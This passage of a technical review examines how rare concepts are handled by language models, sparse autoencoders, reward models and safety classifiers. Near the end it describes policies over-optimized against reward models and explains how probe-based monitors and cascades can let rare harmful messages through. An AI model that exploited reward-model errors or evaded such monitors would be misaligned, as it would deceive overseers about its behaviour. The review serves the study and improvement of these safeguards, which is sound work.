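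Guo and colleagues calculated when it is worth keeping features despite this noise. If all n features have the same frequency p = E/n, dropping one costs an amount proportional to p. Keeping it costs an amount proportional to

p · (E/m) · log(1/p)

The logarithm reflects the higher threshold that rarer features need. The network should therefore keep every feature once m exceeds roughly E log(n/E), up to a constant factor. With 50 features present, this expression is 265 if there are 10,000 features in total and 380 if there are 100,000. The width a model needs depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many exist.

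Their trained networks behaved as predicted. Below the critical width, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had lengths near zero, even though all were equally frequent. When frequencies varied, the rarest features were the last to get directions as the width increased. More frequent features also took up a larger share of the space and received less noise.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, describe the two extremes as weak and strong superposition. Under weak superposition, the network recovers the k most common features and drops the others, so the loss is

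L = E[v²] Σ p(i), summed over all i > k

where v is the strength of a feature when it is present. Under Zipf's law with 100,000 features, keeping the 2,000 most common would lose about 32% of all feature appearances. The rarest feature accounts for less than one appearance in a million, so each loss is tiny, but together they are large.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the feature vectors. This loss is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. Rare features are still represented less well. In the toy networks, the most common features had vectors that were longer than 1 and almost at right angles to each other, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors with larger overlaps.

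Liu and colleagues could move a network from one extreme to the other by changing the weight decay, and strong decay made it drop rare features.

### How much space does a feature get?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

C(i) = |w(i)|⁴ / Σ (w(i) · w(j))²

The sum covers all features j, including i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, ½ for each of two features with equal lengths and opposite directions, and 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

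The loss is lowest when an extra bit of capacity would be equally valuable for every feature that shares space. In a simple network that squares its activations, Scherlis and colleagues solved for this allocation exactly. Let λ be the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. The network drops features with an importance below

2λ / (k − 1)

and makes those in between share. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when their values are usually near zero and occasionally very large. For a feature that is zero except with probability p, when it is 1/√p or −1/√p, the kurtosis is 1/p. At p = 0.1, the network drops features with less than 22% of the importance λ. At p = 0.001, the cut-off is only 0.2%.

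Rarity therefore has two opposite effects. If all features become rarer, they interfere with each other less often, and the network can represent more of them. But if one feature becomes rarer than the others while its strength stays the same, it contributes less to the loss, and the network is more likely to drop it.

### Which regime are real models in?

Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in strong superposition. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector as that feature's direction. The average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions in each vector. After they subtracted a constant for each dataset and model family, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

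This is good evidence that output vectors overlap but weak evidence that models keep rare concepts. Gradients from wrong answers keep the output vectors of even unused tokens at an ordinary length, but nothing comparable forces a middle layer to keep a direction for a rare disease. How loss changes with width is also hard to interpret, because wider models are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth affects the loss.

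In the toy networks, about m²/2 features could have nearly perpendicular directions, where m is the number of dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, that is about 2.1 million features, far more than the number of tokens in any common vocabulary but possibly fewer than the number of concepts in a model's training text.

Some evidence suggests that narrow models drop features. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained small models to imitate a larger language model. In models below a critical width, the loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features. Cammarata's case against superposition concerns individual neurons, so it doesn't settle the question for hidden states.

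### Do models learn skills in order of frequency?

Frequency may also determine when a model learns a feature or skill. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that models learn many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often.

They tested this by training a network on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The kth most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, but the average loss fell smoothly because the sudden drops came at different times.

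If learning a skill takes τ examples of it, then a dataset of D examples is large enough to learn every skill with a frequency above τ/D. With the frequencies in this experiment, the number of learned skills is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/1.4), so ten times as much data yields about five times as many skills.

In real language models the steps are much less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several, perhaps because predicting them takes several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) argues that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

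The optimizer also affects how long rare skills take to learn. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In an alternative model with sign descent, the time needed to learn the skill at rank n is proportional to n. Rare skills still come later, but the delay can be shorter, just as Adam learns rare tokens faster than plain gradient descent does.

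### Linear encoding of facts

Merullo and colleagues studied how the frequency of facts affects their representation in real language models. For a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map approximates them well:

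o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples, and β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation. The same map must work for all musicians and instruments.

To test the map, they used it to edit the hidden state at "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar" instead. The share of such edits that succeed is the map's causality score. This is the measure that had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence counts. Across 24 relations, such as countries and their capitals, the average score exceeded 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count of the pairs passed a certain level:

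| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this, especially since GPT-J had different training data.

The same thresholds held for the OLMo models at eight points in training, which ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens for OLMo 7B. A thousand co-occurrences is about 24 per billion tokens at the earliest point and 0.5 per billion at the last, so the total number of examples seems to matter more than their rate.

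These thresholds are averages for whole relations, so they don't show how often a single fact must appear. A model might handle a fact that appeared ten times by using a map it learned from more common facts of the same kind.

A model can also recall facts for which the linear map is poor. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the linear map for this relation had a causality score of 44% in OLMo 7B. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, so it must store many of these facts in a form that the linear map doesn't capture.

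The statistical model that Merullo and colleagues use to estimate training counts relies on these measures. It is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. For objects in relations left out of its training, such as "The Beatles", the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. To test whether this works across models, they trained the random forest on one language model and applied it to the other. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

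| Count to predict | Applied to | Linear measures | Probabilities and accuracy only | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pair | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pair | OLMo 7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linear measures helped most with predicting object counts in GPT-J. They were hardly better at predicting pair counts in OLMo 7B than always guessing the average, which does well because most of those counts are similar.

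Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's. The method may give a rough idea of which kinds of facts a closed dataset covers, but it can't reliably identify a particular name as rare.

### Why sparse autoencoders miss rare features

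The linear maps only work for relations that researchers choose in advance. To find features without such a list, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W₁(a − b₁) + b₂)

â = W₂ f + b₁

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and each entry of f is a latent. Most latents are zero on any given input. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction â. Training typically minimizes

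|a − â|² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents become active or their activations increase. Some designs simply limit the number of active latents instead.

This loss favors common features for the same reason as in the toy model. If a feature with frequency p adds a vector of length v to the hidden state, giving it a latent lowers the average error by at most about pv². An autoencoder with too few latents will therefore tend to leave out rare features, even if the language model gives them full-length directions.

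Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured this effect in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. They searched for latents that matched particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100 to 200 of each. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that are ever active.

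For the largest dictionary, 1/N is about 83 per billion tokens. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. Even a concept that appears about 8 times per billion, as often as a token that occurs once in WikiText-103, would need roughly 120 million.

Training such a dictionary would also take a lot of data. If learning a latent took, say, 1,000 examples, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would require hidden states from a trillion tokens.

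The autoencoder's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so this experiment can't show whether a concept was too rare for the language model or only for the autoencoder. But Sonnet had clearly learned some concepts for which no latent was found. It could list all the London boroughs, while Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The autoencoder may have represented the others by combining latents, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

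Whatever the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct is in the error, a − â. A small average error can still contain many rare features. Suppose a feature makes up a quarter of the hidden state's squared length when it is present, but appears in only one token in a million. It then accounts for about one part in four million of the total squared length over all tokens. If an autoencoder left just 1% of that total unexplained, it could be missing 40,000 such features.

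### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra latents for new concepts and others to divide concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers. When Templeton and colleagues increased the number of latents from 1 million to 34 million, one latent for San Francisco became eleven more specific ones. The larger dictionaries also contained earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest one. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a punctuation latent splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

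Absorption is a related problem that is harder to detect. Suppose a language model has separate features for "animal" and "okapi", and both are present whenever the text mentions an okapi. An autoencoder could activate a latent for each, but it could also make the okapi latent point in the combined direction of both features and leave the animal latent off. The reconstruction is the same, with one active latent instead of two. Anyone who used the animal latent to search for animals would miss every okapi.

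*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption follows from the autoencoder's training objective. An optimal dictionary has no latent that is active only on inputs where another latent is also active. The gap in the animal latent is therefore not evidence of a gap in the language model.

Absorption should affect moderately rare concepts more than the very rarest ones, because a concept needs its own latent before it can absorb a broader one. If okapis were too rare to get their own latent, the animal latent would probably still respond to them, and whatever distinguishes an okapi from other animals would end up in the reconstruction error.

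Dorrell also found that real autoencoders satisfied these optimality conditions on their own training data but increasingly violated them on datasets further from that data. What researchers learn about a latent from ordinary text may therefore apply less reliably to unusual inputs.

### Tests with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features an autoencoder should find in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing artificial hidden states from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features' base frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, and some are related, like "dog" and "golden retriever".

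None of the autoencoders tested recovered these features perfectly. The benchmark gives every feature a direction, so the failures must come from the autoencoders. Even a feature with a frequency of 0.05% should appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, so the benchmark is weak evidence about concepts that appear only a few times.

In the standard test, the autoencoders have 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. Good reconstruction was also a poor indicator of whether the latents matched real features. One design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the hidden states well by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without learning the features.

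Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, used the same benchmark but with one latent per feature, so a shortage of latents could not explain the failures. They attribute the failures partly to gradient descent, which is slow for rarely active latents, as it is for rare tokens.

If K features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least K times as long to learn as the fastest, or at least √K times as long with Adam. For 16,384 features, these factors are 16,384 and 128. Rescaling the updates by how often each latent is active and how often latents are active together can remove the difference entirely. These calculations assume that the latents' activations stay fixed, but in practice they change during training.

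Their method, BeFOND, combines this rescaling with a more thorough way of choosing which latents to activate. It detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the other autoencoders they tested, which suggests that better training can recover some of the rare features that existing tools miss.

BeFOND also did well on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. When it had 524,288 latents and was trained on 50 million tokens, its single latents identified concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard method trained on the same data. But these figures average over 113 tasks without separating rare concepts from common ones, so they don't show whether BeFOND finds more rare features in real models.

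Tests on image models also have to account for accidental matches. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with concepts that people have labeled in photographs, and suggests that the quality of the matches depends on how common the concepts are. Even an untrained autoencoder matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, because more latents mean more chances for an accidental match. The study therefore subtracts the untrained autoencoder's score. This correction is especially important for rare concepts, since a latent that happens to activate on a few of the right images can easily look like a match.

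### Missing from the model or missed by the tool?

If no latent matches a rare concept, the language model may lack the concept, represent it through a combination of more common features, or have a direction for it that the autoencoder missed. A linear probe, trained on labeled examples of the concept, can help distinguish these cases:

| Probe on new examples | Matching latent? | Likely explanation |
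|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Yes | The model represents the concept, and the autoencoder found it |
| Succeeds | No | The autoencoder missed the concept, or the model represents it through a combination |
| Fails | No | This layer lacks the concept or encodes it nonlinearly, or the probe had too few examples |

The probe must succeed on new examples, because with 2,048 dimensions it can fit almost any labeling of a hundred training examples. It may be difficult to collect enough examples of a rare concept for both training and testing.

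A probe can succeed even if the concept has no direction of its own. For example, a probe for New York City could add up the directions for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State". To check for this, researchers can include test cases that share most of the concept's more general features, such as Buffalo, which is also a large non-capital city in New York State.

A failed probe is weaker evidence because, as the constellations show, a model can store facts in a form that a linear method misses. The model's answers can then serve as a check. If it can reliably answer questions about a concept without clues in the prompt, it must store the information somewhere, even if neither the probe nor the autoencoder found it in the layer examined. If it can't, the information may still be there, since the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' tests often failed to recall rare facts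 they had stored.

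## Do reward models misjudge rare content?

Reward models tend to be less accurate in dialects and in languages with little training data, but they don't consistently score rare content higher or lower. In tests with one-word answers, they tend to give common words higher scores. When the same answers appear in different languages, they tend to give higher scores in the languages with less data. Training a chatbot to get higher scores from these models can turn a small error on an unusual kind of answer into a large change in the chatbot's behavior.

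### From language model to reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already been through pretraining and instruction tuning. They replace the unembedding with a single vector v, so the model computes one score for a whole answer instead of one for every possible next token:

r(x, y) = v · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and h(x, y) is the final hidden state at the answer's last token. For each training pair, with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the Bradley–Terry model (a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons) gives the probability that a person prefers a:

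P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

If a scores 2 points higher than b, for example, P is about 88%. The loss is −log P, and a step of gradient descent changes v as follows:

v ← v + η (1 − P) [h(x, a) − h(x, b)]

The trained vector is therefore the initial vector v₀ plus a weighted sum of differences between preferred and rejected answers. For a new answer with hidden state h, the score is

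v₀ · h + Σ c(i) [h(a, i) − h(b, i)] · h

where c(i) is the total weight of pair i. If h is at right angles to all of these differences, the sum is zero, and training hasn't changed the score at all. Otherwise, the score depends on whether h is more like the preferred answers or the rejected ones.

This is a simplification, because real training also changes the layers below v. But if a kind of answer never occurs in the pairs, nothing in the data directly corrects its score. The score then depends on which familiar answers the model represents similarly, and those similarities come mostly from pretraining.

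Reward models can still score rare content correctly. For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings of open-ended conversations, with no dedicated examples of safety, coding or math. They tested it on RewardBench, a standard English benchmark that checks whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The model was right on 85% of safety comparisons and 87% of coding and math comparisons, compared with 94% for ordinary chat and 71% for a harder set of chats. It did better on subjects with no dedicated examples in its preference data than on difficult cases of the kind of conversation it had trained on.

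### Scoring every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested whether reward models favor common words. They used ten open reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, to score one-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary rather than a sample of answers, which meant about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

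They then used regression to predict a word's score from the logarithm of its frequency in English. Common words are also more positive on average, which could explain the high scores for "best" and "greatest", so they ran another regression that controlled for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive slope, meaning that more common words got higher scores.

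| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain much of the effect for "best", but not for "worst", where a preference for common words works against the preference for negative ones. Controlling for sentiment may also have reduced the sample, since one of the two sentiment lists, AFINN-111, contains only about 2,500 words, and a real effect is harder to detect with fewer words. The counts also don't measure the size of the effect.

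In one exception, a Gemma-based model ranked "sonder" among its ten best answers to "greatest". The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own. But "sonder" is also the ordinary Afrikaans word for "without", so the token may be less rare than the English word.

### Is a preference for common words an error?

A higher score for a common word isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question has no correct answer and people may also prefer "love" to "felicity". To call the preference an error, we would need to know that it is stronger than people's. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from 1.8 million votes on a website where visitors choose between things, people and concepts. The rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29, but the researchers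 did not break the result down by word frequency.

A bias also has to be large enough to change which answer scores higher. Suppose each tenfold increase in a word's frequency adds 0.1 to the score. A word 1,000 times as common as another then scores 0.3 higher, which raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 57%. That would matter between two nearly equal answers but rarely between a good one and a bad one.

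One-word answers are unusual inputs, since most answers in preference data are much longer. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reports that scores for single tokens were a poor guide to scores for whole texts. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate". But when ten reward models scored complete problems with their answers, the differences between dialect and standard English versions were small, and which version scored higher depended on the subject. For example, standard English scored higher on algorithm problems and dialect scored higher on planning problems.

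### What remains from pretraining

Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference for common words comes from the underlying language model, which was first trained to predict likely words. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that reward models do inherit a different kind of bias. Those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high, while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way.

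The researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference pairs to rule out differences in the data as the cause of the gap between them. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen.

These are everyday words. If a rare word occurs in fewer pairs, its inherited score should be even harder to change, but the experiment doesn't test this. One of its analyses treats the difference between two language models' log probabilities as a kind of reward. That difference can be huge for tokens that neither model is likely to produce. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in ten million under the other has a log ratio of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a word with probabilities of 20% and 40%. The researchers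 therefore weighted each difference by the token's average probability, which leaves rare words out of the analysis almost entirely.

### Accuracy across languages

Tests in many languages come closer to how people use reward models. In *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the researchers translated RewardBench into more than 20 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the results and filter out bad translations. Average accuracy fell by 3% for chatbots prompted to act as judges and by more than 8% for trained reward models. The gaps between languages varied widely:

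| Model | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |

Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more data available. But machine translation tends to be better in those languages too, and a bad translation can make the better answer harder to recognize. To estimate this effect, Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker translation system, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 3%. After the filtering, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original choice of the better answer 94 to 98% of the time.

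URM was 12 points less accurate in Hebrew than its average across all the languages, while BTRM's accuracy in Hebrew was almost the same as its own average. Both models judged the same translations of the same tasks, so neither poor translation nor task difficulty can fully explain URM's result. The amount of Hebrew each model saw in training could plausibly explain the difference, but the study didn't measure it.

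Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built most of *MM-Eval* by collecting or writing examples in each language instead of translating a whole English benchmark. The 12 reward models and prompted judges they tested averaged 68.9% accuracy, and accuracy fell in low-resource languages on tests of safety and linguistic knowledge. They also took reading exercises that people had translated into 122 languages and made bad versions by shuffling their parts. Good versions scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while bad versions scored higher. Every language had the same exercises, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this.

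Some of these results are out of date. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beats the 2024 results on M-RewardBench. Better prompts can also help existing models. In *Relic* (2025), adding examples from high-resource languages to the prompt raised accuracy on Bodo, a language of northeastern India, by 12.8%. The reward model could apparently judge Bodo better than its scores without those examples suggested.

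### Higher scores in less common languages

A reward model can rank answers correctly within each language while giving one language much higher scores than another. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), four reward models scored the same content in 23 languages. Languages that made up less of the web tended to get higher scores (rank correlation −0.81), and English had the lowest average score.

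These differences matter when developers apply one threshold to all languages. With the threshold at the median score, one Skywork model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones in the safety test. Yet it picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the worse answer, which treated the premise as true, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

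The Bradley–Terry loss can't correct such a shift. Suppose we add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

If a prompt and both answers are in Ukrainian, an extra 5 points for Ukrainian cancels out, so the loss and the accuracy on pairs stay the same. A preference for common words doesn't generally cancel, because the two answers use different words. This may be why the two biases can run in opposite directions, although it doesn't explain where the language shift comes from. Prompted judges, which don't need Bradley–Terry training, had a similar shift.

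Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured how unlikely each answer was under the underlying language model, as the sum of −log p over its tokens, and found that less likely answers tended to score higher. But language still predicted the score after they accounted for this likelihood, and within a single language the relationship varied by model and subject. Zhou and colleagues say professionals produced the translations, whereas Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate, so odd wording could also have affected the scores.

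### Rewording, dialect and subject

Reward models also make mistakes on familiar content in a new form. Wu and colleagues reworded RewardBench in 28 ways, from paraphrases and typos to misleading comments in computer code. Their own reward model lost the following accuracy, in percentage points:

| Subject | Paraphrase only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| Harder chat | 6.6 | 16.6 |
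| Safety | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| Coding and math | 4.9 | 20.7 |

Safety, coding and math all had no dedicated examples in the preference data, yet safety lost the most under paraphrase and coding and math lost the least. A paraphrase also isn't necessarily rarer than the original, so these results mainly show how fragile the scores are.

The math problems in RewardBench are a clearer case of a rare combination. The correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Both formats are familiar, but a correct solution with its answer under "# Answer" may be unfamiliar.

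Dialect tests keep the task the same while making the wording less common in the training data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench examples into African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted examples, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

The rules may have caused part of this drop. In a validation study, speakers had rated the spelling rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues compared raw scores, every model scored the mainstream English answers higher than their converted versions. They then scored about 2,400 texts, mostly tweets, that people had written in African American Language and others had rewritten in mainstream English. Nine models scored the African American Language versions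 significantly higher, and six scored the mainstream ones higher. The original often outscored the rewrite in both tests, which suggests that reward models may penalize awkward rewriting as well as dialect. However, the second test had no prompts, so the two aren't fully comparable.

### Minority preferences

Some content is common but appears mostly in one kind of context. In the comparison with website votes, human voters ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. Counting how often the phrase appears would not reveal this problem.

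When people disagree, a reward model can also fit its data perfectly and still contradict a minority's preferences. If 90% of people prefer answer a and 10% prefer b, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when a's score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than b's. The model then ranks a above b for every user, including those who prefer b. More data from the same population would not change this ranking.

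Culture often determines which answer is in the minority. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests knowledge, values, safety and language use across ten cultures. *CRISP* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that strong general performance doesn't necessarily carry over to preferences that depend on culture.

### Do internal differences explain the errors?

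Few of these studies look inside the reward models, so most links between internal rarity and reward errors are inferred:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Word frequency and the score of a one-word answer | Measured, but partly explained by sentiment |
| The base model's biases and reward scores | Measured for values, inferred for word frequency |
| The base model's surprise and reward scores | Measured across languages, inconsistent within them |
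| A language's resources and ranking accuracy | Measured, but hard to separate from translation quality |
| Neurons for rare cases and reward errors | Inferred |

Liu, who also led the work on rare-token neurons, suggests in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) that reward models have separate circuits for rare preferences, and that these circuits are unreliable because they get little training. The paper reports no experiments. It gives an upper bound on the error for rare cases, which shrinks as the number of rare training examples grows, but an upper bound can't show that the error is large. The evidence for dedicated rare-token neurons in ordinary language models is also weak.

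Elle measured internal differences on dialect texts, though in language models rather than reward models. The loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on African American English than on standard English with the same meaning. The gradients from two such versions of a problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated texts in standard English. But this similarity had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether the model answered both versions correctly. So a large internal difference doesn't always mean a wrong answer, and the same may be true of reward models.

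### Optimizing against the reward model

Errors on rare answers would matter less if chatbots seldom produced such answers, but training can make them common. Developers adjust the chatbot, called the policy at this stage, to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

where π₀ is the starting policy and β controls how much the score counts. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an unusual type that the preference data don't cover. It is no better than the others, but the reward model scores it 2 points too high. As β increases, its share of the answers grows:

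| β | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 96% |

If the reward model instead scored this type 2 points too low, the policy would almost stop producing it, but this would affect only one answer in 1,000. Optimization therefore amplifies errors that give rare answers scores that are too high. Even without further training, a system that samples 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 47% chance of sampling at least one answer of a type that makes up 1% of its output.

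A preference for common words would grow in the same way. If the score of a one-word answer includes γ log f, where f is the word's frequency, training multiplies the word's probability by f^(βγ). With βγ = 0.1, training doubles the odds of a word relative to one that is 1,000 times rarer. The starting policy's probabilities already reflect word frequency, so the reward model would in effect count it twice. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to generic chatbot answers, but they didn't train a chatbot to test this.

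Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found direct evidence that policies can be optimized too far against a reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimized policies against smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point, but not how rare its answers were in the preference data, so the role of rarity is still an inference.

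Wu and colleagues showed that making a reward model more consistent can improve the chatbot's answers. During training, they added a penalty when an answer y and its paraphrase y′ got different scores:

α [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on reworded ordinary chats. When the researchers used this reward model to choose the best of 64 answers or to select training examples, a language model judged the results better than the standard version's in up to 59% of comparisons. Another option is to use ensembles or uncertainty estimates, which can lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. To test the role of rarity directly, researchers could sort a policy's answers by how closely the preference data cover them, then have people check whether the overrated answers are mostly the least covered.

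## Do safety classifiers miss unusual forms of harm?

Many safety classifiers miss more harm in languages and formats that their training data barely cover, and a good overall score can hide these misses. Some also wrongly flag harmless text more often in less common languages and dialects. But most studies assume that the difficult inputs were rare in training rather than counting them, and errors in labels and translations probably explain part of the difference in error rates.

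### The main designs

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to moderate text. Its prompt usually contains a list of forbidden content and the message to check. The model generates a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the type of harm. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard covers 14 types of harm and supports eight languages.

Probes reuse the hidden states that the chatbot computes anyway. The simplest one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden state x(j) at each of the message's n tokens, from a middle layer, and averages a linear score:

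s = b + (1/n) Σ w · x(j)

A linear probe learns its weights w and bias b from labeled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the chatbot, with almost no extra computation.

A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that receives a written description of the harm along with the message. It needs no labeled examples, but running a second large model can double the computation required. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that prompting was a reasonable baseline and that probes could do substantially better with enough training data. There may not be enough training data for a rare type of harm.

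Developers can also combine a probe with a prompted model. In Google DeepMind's version, called a cascade, the probe scores every message, and the prompted model checks only those with scores between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of messages to the prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. But if the probe confidently scores a rare attack as harmless, the prompted model never checks it.

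### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 harmful messages, of which 200 are of a rare kind. Recall is the share of harmful messages it catches.

| Kind of harm | Messages | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 95% | 9,310 | 490 |
| Rare | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 93.9% | 9,390 | 610 |

The rare kind makes up 2% of the messages and about 20% of the misses. If the classifier missed all 200 rare messages, overall recall would still be 93.1%.

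Scoring each slice separately reveals the problem, but only if the test contains enough rare cases. A random sample of 500 harmful messages would include about ten of the rare kind. If the classifier's true recall on that kind is 40%, it could catch anywhere from one to seven of them. Even with 200 rare cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

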